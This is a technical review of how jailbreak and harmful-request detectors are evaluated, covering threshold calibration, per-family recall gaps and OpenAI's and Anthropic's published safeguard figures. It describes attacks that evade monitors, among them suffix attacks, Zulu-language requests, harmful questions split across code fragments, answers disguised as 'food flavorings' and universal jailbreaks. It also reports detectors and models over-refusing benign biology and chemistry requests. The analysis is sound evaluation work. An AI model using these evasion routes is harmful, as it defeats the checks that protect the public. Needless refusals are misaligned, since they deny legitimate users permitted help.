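Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the calibration on 200 Dolly prompts. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to the intended 5%. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of what real users typed into a public chatbot demo, the same thresholds gave an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

The linear probe, GradSafe and perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three. On real prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Chance explains only a little of the excess. With 200 calibration prompts, a threshold meant for 5% could plausibly give up to about 9% on new prompts of the same kind, and most of the ToxicChat figures are above that.

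Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results on Llama 2, with recall averaged over the twelve attack families and both FPRs measured on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Recall, Dolly threshold | FPR, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 4.0% |
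| GradSafe | 77.5% | 7.8% | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 7.8% | 48.8% | 4.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 16.2% | 25.2% | 6.0% |

The probe's recall fell from 95.4% to 70.5% only because the threshold changed, and its scores are the same in both cases. For every thousand benign prompts from real users, the Dolly threshold produces 198 false alarms and the ToxicChat threshold produces 40. Reporting "95.4% recall at 5% FPR" would be accurate for users whose prompts resemble Dolly's, but for users who write like those in ToxicChat, recall is 70.5%.

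The table also shows that a comparison between detectors can mislead even when they share a calibration set. At a nominal FPR of 5%, the probe beats GradSafe by 18 points with thresholds from Dolly, but by only 0.8 points with thresholds from ToxicChat. Nearly all of the 18-point lead came from the probe's higher realised FPR.

MTK's headline result drops in the same way. With the Dolly threshold, Tehabsim and colleagues found 92.9% recall on GCG prompts for Llama 2, close to the published 95%. With the ToxicChat threshold, recall was 42.9%. The released data contain only 42 such prompts for Llama 2, so these figures correspond to 39 and 18 detected prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is 29% to 58%, which is still far below the published result.

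Another table from Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. It lists MTK's recall on GCG prompts as 74% at 1% FPR and 93% at 5% FPR. Their main tests took some of their benign prompts from ToxicChat, and if this test did too, the two studies disagree. Tehabsim and colleagues couldn't repeat this test exactly because the released code lacks the step that sets the threshold.

### Why Dolly gives the wrong threshold

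Dolly prompts score lower than real ones, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason is that their benign reference sets include 300 Dolly prompts, so the calibration prompts resemble text that the detectors already treat as typically benign.

When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, the realised FPR was still lower than with Dolly, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the difference. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. An operator without traffic of its own would therefore do better to calibrate on real conversations from elsewhere than on curated instructions.

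Benign calibration prompts can also be too difficult. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors by setting each threshold for a 1% FPR on one benign collection and then applying it elsewhere. One detector missed 14% of a set of jailbreaks with the threshold from one collection and 95% with the threshold from another. If the calibration prompts score higher than ordinary traffic, the threshold is too high and the operator loses recall unnecessarily.

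A new threshold is enough only if the detector still ranks attacks above benign items. In *SpecGuard* (2026), which is about hidden backdoors in models, the ranking held when the type of input changed (AUROC was 0.874 on the hardest type), and mainly the threshold had to change.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five detectors that read hidden states. Their AUROCs were at least 0.996 on the kind of data they were trained on, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless twin. The original thresholds flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless twins. Refitting the thresholds to such pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%.

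A developer can build this kind of change into the test. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers trained on random traffic from one Google product and took the benign test prompts from another. They also used only coding prompts in the test set and only non-coding ones in the validation set. An FPR from such a test is more likely to hold for new users than one from a random split of a single dataset.

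### Families that the average hides

With thresholds from ToxicChat, MTK's realised FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%, reasonably close to the target. Its average recall was between 55% and 74%, but it caught almost all of some families and almost none of others. The table gives AUROC and then recall for five of the twelve families.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
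| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

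SAA combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm. The Zulu family consists of harmful requests in Zulu.

On Llama 2, MTK has a slightly higher AUROC for SAA than for PAIR, but it catches 77% of the PAIR prompts and only 11% of the SAA prompts. This happens because the SAA prompts have nearly identical scores, so a threshold catches nearly all of them or nearly none, as with tied confidence scores. If their scores were exactly equal, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean that 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than the SAA prompts, and recall would jump from zero to 100% at that FPR.

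The measured curve looks much like this. SAA recall on Llama 2 rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false alarms on the 500 test prompts. Normal score distributions with the same AUROC would give a recall of about 73% at 5.4% FPR.

For 27 false alarms in 500, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR is 3.7% to 7.7%, which includes both operating points. An operator who used a sample of this size to set a threshold at 5% FPR couldn't know whether the detector would catch a tenth of these attacks or all of them. On Llama 3, however, Tehabsim and colleagues consider the failure on SAA stable.

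The released SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the suffix, so 500 of them carry much less information than 500 independent attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the template and suffixes with 850 different requests. MTK's recall barely changed, at 11.2% on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Removing the suffix raised recall to 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix prevents MTK from detecting requests it would otherwise catch. However, some of the prompts with suffixes may no longer work as jailbreaks, because the suffixes were not optimised for the new requests.

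MTK isn't the only detector with such gaps. Of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four models, 11 have at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20%. Without SAA, nine combinations do, and in eight of those the Zulu prompts are one such family. In other cases, the detector ranks the prompts badly. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, so it nearly always scores the attack lower than a benign prompt, and lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

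### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

An FPR of 5% is high for a public service that blocks whatever it flags. Tehabsim and colleagues regard 1% as more realistic and report results at both rates. The ranges in this table cover the four models, and recall is again the mean over the twelve families.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Recall, 5% target | Recall, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
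| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

The linear probe on Llama 3 has the highest recall of any internal detector at the 1% target, 41.6%. MTK has the highest AUROC on that model, 0.962 compared with the probe's 0.938, but its recall at the 1% target is only 17.4%.

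On Llama 2, even perplexity does better than MTK at this target. It catches 17.1% of attacks at a realised FPR of 0.6%, while MTK catches 12.5% at 1.4%. A reader who saw only the AUROCs, 0.574 for perplexity and 0.935 for MTK, would surely choose MTK.

About half of perplexity's 17.1% comes from SAA. Perplexity caught SAA's odd suffixes every time on three of the four models, while no internal detector caught more than 10% of SAA prompts on any model at the 1% target. Running perplexity alongside an internal detector would therefore close this large gap with little overhead. But their false alarms would add up, so each would need a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%. An attacker who knew about the perplexity check could also search for a suffix that reads more naturally.

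The means depend on which families are in the test. Each of the twelve families has equal weight, although some have 500 prompts and one has 19, and three are versions of the same persuasion attack written by different models. A test set with two more suffix attacks would favour perplexity.

The 1% rates are also imprecise, because 1% of 500 benign test prompts is only five. MTK's highest recall at the 1% target, 36.9% on Vicuna, came with an actual FPR of 2.0%.

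### What happens when the reference examples change

MTK uses 1,600 reference prompts, chosen partly at random. Zhang and colleagues tested several sources and sizes for this set and found consistently strong results, but they judged them by AUROC. With one set of malicious prompts, replacing Dolly with another source of benign prompts lowered AUROC from 0.929 to 0.818. Recall at a fixed FPR can change much more than AUROC does.

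Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which were in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each change, they refitted MTK and set a new threshold for 5% FPR on real prompts. Each figure is an average over three reference sets, so the starting values differ from those in the table of attack families.

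| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall on SAA** | | | | |
| Original reference set | 4.0% | 0.2% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35.7% | 0.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |
| **Mean recall on the other eleven families** | | | | |
| Original reference set | 61.0% | 78.5% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 55.5% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
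| SAA-like replacements | 56.4% | 72.7% | 9.5% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean recall on the other families fell about six percentage points compared with the control. The results on Vicuna were similar. On Llama 2, recall on the other families was no lower than in the control. The change failed on Mistral, where recall on SAA fell slightly and recall on everything else fell to less than a quarter of the control's.

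MTK's formula explains why the examples matter so much. On the three models where MTK missed SAA, the attack prompts had fewer malicious reference prompts near them than ordinary benign prompts did. MTK detects unusual sequences of ranks, and the sequences for these attacks weren't unusual in a way it could detect. If all 200 SAA-like examples were closer to an attack than any benign example, the value at that layer would rise from 5.5 to 205.5. The losses on other families probably occur because the new examples also raise the scores of some benign prompts, which raises the threshold.

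A developer who finds that an attack gets past a detector will usually add examples of it, test again and report the new recall on that attack. Anthropic has also updated a detector on Claude Fable 5 against one technique. For Llama 3, a developer reporting this way could show recall rising from 0.2% to 100% with the FPR still at 5%, but would omit the six-point loss in recall on eleven other attack families.

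Average recall wouldn't reveal the loss either, since over all twelve families it rises from 72.3% in the control to 75.0%. Readers need recall for each family before and after the update, with the threshold reset to the same realised FPR. The control is also useful because on Llama 2 it shows that the loss on other families came from replacing examples at all, not from the SAA-like examples in particular.

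### Lucky seeds

The random seed in MTK's code determines which reference prompts MTK uses and which attack prompts go into the test. The developers supply one seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the code with about 50 seeds per model and ranked the runs by mean AUROC. The supplied seed came second on Llama 2 and first on the other three models.

Four arbitrary seeds would rank that high about once in three million tries. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about how the developers chose the supplied seeds, but the published figures show MTK near its best. On Mistral, MTK catches every SAA prompt with the supplied seed, but its median recall over 50 seeds is 30.3%, and individual runs range from 0% to 100%. The range was the same when they fixed the test prompts and redrew only the reference set.

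Zhang and colleagues report averages over three runs, with standard deviations that mostly round to zero. Those runs probably shared a reference set, in which case the standard deviations don't measure how much the results vary with the choice of reference set.

A few reference prompts can change the results. The malicious set for Llama 2 contained three entries of leftover formatting, which were often close to SAA prompts. Across the 50 seeds, MTK's AUROC on SAA rose with the number of these entries in the set (rank correlation 0.83), and it fell when Tehabsim and colleagues replaced them with ordinary malicious prompts. The leftover entries had little effect on recall at 5% FPR, but they may have contributed to the supplied seed's high rank.

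### Small models and published attacks

All four chat models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. The recall figures may not apply to larger models, whose hidden states might separate attacks from benign prompts more cleanly. The problem with thresholds is less likely to depend on the model, since it also affected perplexity, which doesn't use hidden states.

The implementations also differ from the originals. Jiang and colleagues designed HiddenDetect for models that take images as well as text, and Tehabsim and colleagues used a text-only adaptation. They had the official version of GradSafe only for Llama 2, so they adapted it for the other models. They warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors. The comparison between GradSafe and the linear probe on Llama 2 is more reliable because it uses the official version of GradSafe.

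The attackers in this study send published prompts and don't adapt to the detector, which they know nothing about. The study counts every such prompt as an attack because its audit found the harm labels unreliable. Zhang and colleagues did test attackers who optimise against MTK. With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK still caught 76% of their prompts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Recall against the same attackers would probably be lower at a true 5% FPR on real prompts, but neither study measured it.

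## OpenAI's biological-risk monitor: 98.7% recall and what the figure rests on

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on publicly available prompts. OpenAI (2025) instead recruited people to attack o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, before releasing them in April 2025. It saved the conversations in which the attackers succeeded, counted how many its detector would have caught, and reported a recall of 98.7%.

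The figure comes from the models' system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. The detector covers biological and chemical risk and can block the model's response. OpenAI calls it a "reasoning monitor" because it is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In about 1,000 hours of work on biological risk, red teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the detector's blocking rules on those conversations and found that it would have caught 305 of them, or 98.7%.

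The card gives no threshold, precision or FPR for this detector. Red teamers decided which conversations were unsafe, but the card doesn't report how many red teamers there were or whether anyone checked their labels. It may cover the detector so briefly because the detector was an extra precaution. OpenAI's rules require a report on safeguards when a model reaches the "High" level of biological capability, and OpenAI had concluded that neither model did.

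### Four misses in 309

An exact confidence interval for recall comes from asking which miss rates could plausibly have produced four misses. At the upper limit $m$, a sample of 309 would contain four or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{309}{i}\, m^i (1-m)^{309-i} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 3.3\%$$

The same calculation for four or more misses gives a lower limit of about 0.35% for the miss rate. The 95% interval for recall is therefore 96.7% to 99.6%, and the Wilson formula gives almost the same range. The corresponding miss rates differ about ninefold, from about one attack in 280 to one in 30.

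The interval also assumes that the 309 conversations are independent, which they probably aren't. A red teamer who finds a method that works will use it again, and a detector that catches it once will usually catch it the next time. If the conversations carried only as much information as 103 independent ones, the lower end of the Wilson interval would drop to about 94%. The card doesn't include the number of people or methods behind the conversations, so readers can't correct for this.

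### Attacks on a model that nobody was blocking

The red teamers were trying to get harmful answers out of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had to simulate the blocking afterwards, which implies that the detector wasn't stopping them at the time. The red teamers therefore had no reason to make a conversation look harmless to the detector, and no blocks to learn from. The 98.7% is recall on attacks aimed only at the models.

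The sample also leaves out failed attempts, as Silverstein and colleagues' did, and any attack family the red teamers didn't think of. OpenAI calls it a "challenging set", which seems fair compared with what an ordinary user might type. Recall could well be higher on clumsy misuse, but it would probably be lower on attacks designed to get past the detector, as happened when Xin and colleagues adapted an attack to OpenAI's Moderation service. OpenAI says the test doesn't cover attackers who try new strategies after a block, and that the company relies on additional human monitoring for those.

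The card gives no FPR for the biological detector, so the recall figure doesn't rule out heavy overblocking. A detector that blocked every conversation about biology would have caught all 309. Another test in the same card shows why the FPR matters. OpenAI tested its protections for image generation on both harmful and benign requests. When GPT-4o decided which requests to refuse, 96% of results were safe and 86% of benign requests went through. With o3 in that role, 98% of results were safe, but only 55% of benign requests went through. OpenAI describes the models as performing "at parity", yet refusals of benign requests roughly tripled, which the safety percentages alone don't show. Most of that difference presumably comes from the models' own refusals, so it isn't evidence about the biological detector.

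### Fifty attempts

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one block. If the detector catches each attempt with probability $r$, regardless of what happened before, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - r^n$$

| Attempts | Recall 96.7% | Recall 98.7% | Recall 99.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 29% | 12% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 81% | 48% | 18% |
| 100 | 97% | 73% | 33% |

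At the reported recall, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 48% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The outer columns, which use the two ends of the confidence interval, show that the test can't establish whether the monitor would usually catch all 50 attempts or usually miss at least one.

Each of the 309 "attempts" is a conversation that had already produced something a red teamer considered unsafe, so the model's own refusals had failed. The red teamers needed a little over three hours of work for each such conversation, and at that rate 50 would have taken about 160 hours.

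Attempts aren't independent either, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Someone who repeats a method that the detector recognises will keep getting blocked. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a 13% chance of success on each attempt and the other nine have none. Average recall is still 98.7%, but after 50 attempts only about 10% of attackers have got anything through, compared with 48% under the formula. Those who succeed get through about once in every eight attempts. An attacker who learns from each block does better over time, and one who finds a method that works every time can keep using it.

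OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* system card reports attacks of this last kind. ChatGPT agent browses the web and uses software on a user's behalf, and it was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biological capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards over four rounds, beginning with o3 and an earlier version of OpenAI's protections. It found seven universal attacks, which work on many harmful requests. The testers could read OpenAI's policy text and the detectors' reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI says it patched all seven attacks. The card doesn't specify whether the earlier version of the protections was the one that scored 98.7%.

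### What a ban changes

A blocked attempt also tells the operator something about the user. For ChatGPT agent, automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to create a biological threat and ban them, and OpenAI takes measures to stop them from returning under other accounts. If a ban follows $k$ blocked attempts, the chance of getting at least one attempt through before the ban is

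$$1 - r^k$$

With 98.7% recall and a limit of three blocks per account, an attacker has a 3.8% chance of getting at least one request past the monitor before the account is cut off, however patient they are. At three attempts per account, making 50 attempts would take about 17 accounts. OpenAI doesn't publish its actual limit, and an attacker can continue while a human reviewer works through the queue, so the real chance is probably higher.

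OpenAI also argues that one harmful answer isn't enough to build a biological weapon. In its threat model, an attacker has to use the model persistently for weeks or months. If the attacker needed ten answers and each attempt had a 1.3% chance of getting through, they would need about 770 attempts on average and be blocked about 760 times. A universal attack removes the need for so many attempts, which is why OpenAI has made preventing such attacks the core of its work on safeguards.

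OpenAI tested enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process. Every red teamer active in those two days entered the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts, so recall by account was 100%. But red teamers attack all day, and a real attacker who sends a few careful requests a week would generate far fewer flags. The card also doesn't report how many ordinary users the same process would have put in the queue.

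That number depends on the FPR, which matters more when flags add up. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of a biologist's conversations and the errors are independent, the biologist has a 32% chance of at least three flags after 100 conversations. Human review should prevent most wrongful bans, but each case takes a reviewer's time, and a stricter limit that stops attackers sooner will also catch more biologists.

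### 83.8% on a harder test

ChatGPT agent has a cascade of two detectors. A fast "topical classifier" checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor decides whether the text contains dangerous help and whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the two separately.

OpenAI tested the first detector on prompts and replies chosen to represent production traffic, with synthetic labels for what counts as biology. It set the threshold for a recall of at least 95%, and measured a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of the items this detector flags are therefore unrelated to biology, but this does little harm because they only go to the second detector.

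The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI built this test set partly from successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the earlier version would score zero on that part by construction. The rest included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The results therefore don't show that the detector had got worse since o3. Biology experts labelled every item and compared their judgments, which is better than relying on the red teamers' own flags. But the card doesn't give the number of items. With 100 dangerous items, the 95% interval for recall would be about 75% to 90%, and with 1,000 it would be 81% to 86%.

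The FPR is missing here too, and precision alone isn't enough to recover it. If a share $\pi$ of the test set is dangerous,

$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For the reasoning monitor, the first two factors multiply to 0.457. The implied FPR would be 46% if half the test set were dangerous, 15% if a quarter were, and 5% if a tenth were. The actual share of dangerous questions is unknown, unlike in OpenAI's Guardrails benchmark. Even if it were known, the resulting FPR would apply to deliberately difficult biology questions, not to ordinary traffic.

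OpenAI says it prioritized safety by aiming for high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses. It expects unnecessary refusals to be a more likely problem than leaks, and plans a less restricted version for vetted researchers. The 16 red teamers, all with relevant PhDs, reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious in a safe conversation about biology. These reports confirm that unnecessary refusals happen but don't give a rate, because nobody counted the safe conversations that went smoothly.

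Favouring recall is easy to defend when a missed attack could contribute to a pandemic. Whether the balance is right depends on how many legitimate users the monitor wrongly flags, which the card doesn't report. The card is a public summary of an internal report that also contains details OpenAI considers useful to attackers. The exact threshold might be one of those details, but an FPR on ordinary biology questions would help an attacker much less.

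### The same figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reprints the ChatGPT agent results. GPT-5 used the same detectors, so OpenAI didn't test them again. The old figures may still hold, but a detector that reads replies can perform differently when another model writes them, and GPT-5 was newly trained to give partial, high-level answers where older models would refuse.

Some new evidence comes from red teaming on a platform run by Gray Swan, where participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreaks, which fell into six groups by method. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group and found that the detector would have blocked 58 of the 60, or 96.7%. It attributes the other two to grading mistakes, so by its account the detector missed nothing in the sample.

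With no misses in 58 conversations, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. But the ten examples in a group share a method, and if the detector tends to catch all or none of a group, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 58. If the detector catches six methods out of six, it could still miss up to 39% of all such methods, at 95% confidence. The sample also gives each method equal weight, regardless of how often the attackers used it.

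In a separate campaign, 19 red teamers with PhDs in biology worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon and that the detector would have blocked all three. Blocking three out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 37%.

Outside testers found weaknesses that these percentages don't show. FAR.AI, a research organisation, had warned that ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. On GPT-5, it found a possible attack that got past the detectors but made the answers much worse. The UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was patching when it published the card. OpenAI says that developing this jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. On the Gray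 Swan platform, the system blocked attackers once every four messages on average, which makes OpenAI's claim plausible for someone developing an attack but less reassuring about someone who receives the finished method from them.

### Which figures can be compared

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for its biological safeguards. It describes a similar cascade for cybersecurity but gives no recall, precision or FPR for either detector. It acknowledges that the system is likely to flag some important and valuable uses.

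The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure the model's own resistance, with the production detectors switched off. In one test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if all $n$ fail. This test measures directly what the formula for repeated attempts can only estimate, but for the model rather than the detectors. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, which is another reason attempts after a flag differ from those before it.

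| Card | What OpenAI tested | Test set | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Reasoning monitor, simulated blocking | 309 conversations flagged by red teamers | 98.7% | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | First detector: is it biology? | Sample representing production traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Second detector: is it dangerous? | Earlier misses and borderline cases | 83.8% | 64.7% | not given |
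| GPT-5, August 2025 | Both detectors | Reprinted from ChatGPT agent | 96.0%, 83.8% | 73.7%, 64.7% | not given |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Detector on model output, simulated blocking | 60 jailbreaks from six groups | 96.7% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Cybersecurity cascade | none reported | not given | not given | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (jailbreak tests) | Model without production detectors | Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers | not a detector test | not a detector test | not a detector test |

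These recall figures don't show a trend, because the 98.7%, 83.8% and 96.7% come from three test sets with different rules for what to include. The only figures that match across two cards were copied from one to the other. The first detector's 96.0% measures how well it recognises biology, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

OpenAI did keep its tests constant when measuring the models' own behaviour. On one set of difficult biology prompts, the share of safe replies was 82.9% for o3, 87.9% for ChatGPT agent and 92.1% for the main GPT-5 reasoning model. These figures are comparable because the GPT-5 card reuses the prompts from the ChatGPT agent card. Running each new detector on the original 309 conversations would have given a similar series, but once developers had trained on the misses, it could only have shown whether a detector had got worse.

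OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores are generally not comparable with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi makes the same complaint about an earlier model's card, and adds that readers often wonder whether a score is good when they have nothing to compare it to.

OpenAI has the means to measure the missing false-positive rate (FPR) for its biological detector. The GPT-5.4 card reports both recall and the true-negative rate (one minus the FPR) for detectors that look for misbehaviour in the model's own reasoning. For a different test, OpenAI took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model regenerate the last reply in each, and estimated how often those replies would break OpenAI's rules. Running the biological detector on the same conversations would give its block rate, from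 which OpenAI could estimate the FPR.

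## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: measuring false positives on live traffic

OpenAI's system cards give recall for the company's biological-risk detectors but no false-positive rate. Anthropic does publish a figure for false positives, the share of live traffic that its detectors refuse. In January 2026 it reported a share of 0.05%, an "87% drop" from its first generation of detectors. However, the two figures behind that percentage are defined differently and come from different traffic. A like-for-like table in the accompanying paper indicates a drop of about a third.

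### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two detectors with Claude. One reads the user's input. After each token (a word or part of a word) of Claude's reply, the other predicts whether the full reply will be harmful. If its score crosses the threshold, the reply stops.

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the "constitution" used to generate their training data, a list of plain-language rules about what to block (such as how to purify restricted chemicals) and what to allow (such as explanations of high-school chemistry). The researchers had a language model without safety training write requests and replies for each category, then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

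The paper describes three versions of the system, and its best-known results don't all come from the same one. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Subject | Robustness test | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | Over 3,000 hours of red teaming | About 44% |
| Improved version | CBRN | Sample of queries from that red teaming | About 1.74% |
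| Chemical version | Chemical weapons | Synthetic jailbreak prompts | 0.38 points more than without detectors |

The red teamers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a bounty of up to $15,000. None found a single method that got the model to answer all ten in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the system they attacked refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so this result and the 0.38 points can't be reported as measurements of the same system.

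For the chemical version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall that stayed within three limits. The detectors could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the FPR on single WildChat prompts could be at most 5%. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the detectors in place, so the detectors stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

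All of these prompts were variations on ten questions about chemical weapons, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attacks. A detector that reads a reply as it is generated can also stop it too late. In a separate check on 10,000 attacks, a language model judged that 117 of the truncated replies already contained harmful information.

### What the 0.38 points measure

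Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical version on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, over the model without detectors. Anthropic said in its announcement of the system that the increase was not statistically significant.

That phrase suggests a minimum for the total refusal rate. With two samples of 5,000, a difference of 0.38 points is significant on the standard test unless the unguarded model already refuses about 0.8% of conversations or more. If Anthropic used that test, the guarded model must have refused more than 1.1% in total.

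The detectors appear to have increased refusals. The two refusal rates seem to come from the same 5,000 conversations, and a detector can add refusals but can't remove the model's own. If so, 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, and the Wilson interval for the increase is 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. Anthropic's published error bars don't show this because they treat the two rates separately.

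The average also covers users with very different false positive rates. On 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the detectors blocked another 3.4%, nine times the increase on general traffic. The FPR was 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and 1.50% on the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger detectors produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small detectors aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

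### Cheaper detectors from the model's own activations

The extra compute gave Anthropic a reason to look for detectors that use less. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025) compared dedicated detectors of several sizes with detectors that reuse the main model's activations, the numbers it computes anyway while it reads a prompt. They trained every detector to recognise requests for help with biological weapons.

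They judged the detectors on FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. A single FPR was too noisy for them, and ordinary AUROC gives too little weight to the low end, so they measured the area under the ROC curve with FPR on a logarithmic scale. If a perfect detector scores 1, this is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \text{recall}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}$$

Here the range of false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas in ordinary AUROC it would count one tenth as much.

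The simplest candidates were linear probes. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest dedicated detector, because averaging dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long text. A better probe scored every token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. It performed between dedicated detectors that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model, while adding almost no compute. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a dedicated detector that uses 25% as much compute as the main model.

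These rankings are more useful than the FPRs themselves. The harmless test items included OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful requests, so the FPRs would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic.

The attacks are a selected sample too. About 4,000 were transformed versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions. Another 2,500 came from the red teaming of the 2025 prototype. The researchers kept only those for which the output detector had judged the reply harmful, so this group excludes attacks that the detector missed. No one attacked the new detectors directly, which Cunningham and colleagues call an important caveat. They note that probes could be weaker under direct attack because they are part of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

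### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes the next generation of the classifiers. Attackers had found two ways around the separate input and output detectors. They could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also make the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A reply about food flavorings looks harmless unless the detector also sees the request, so Anthropic switched to one detector that reads the whole exchange.

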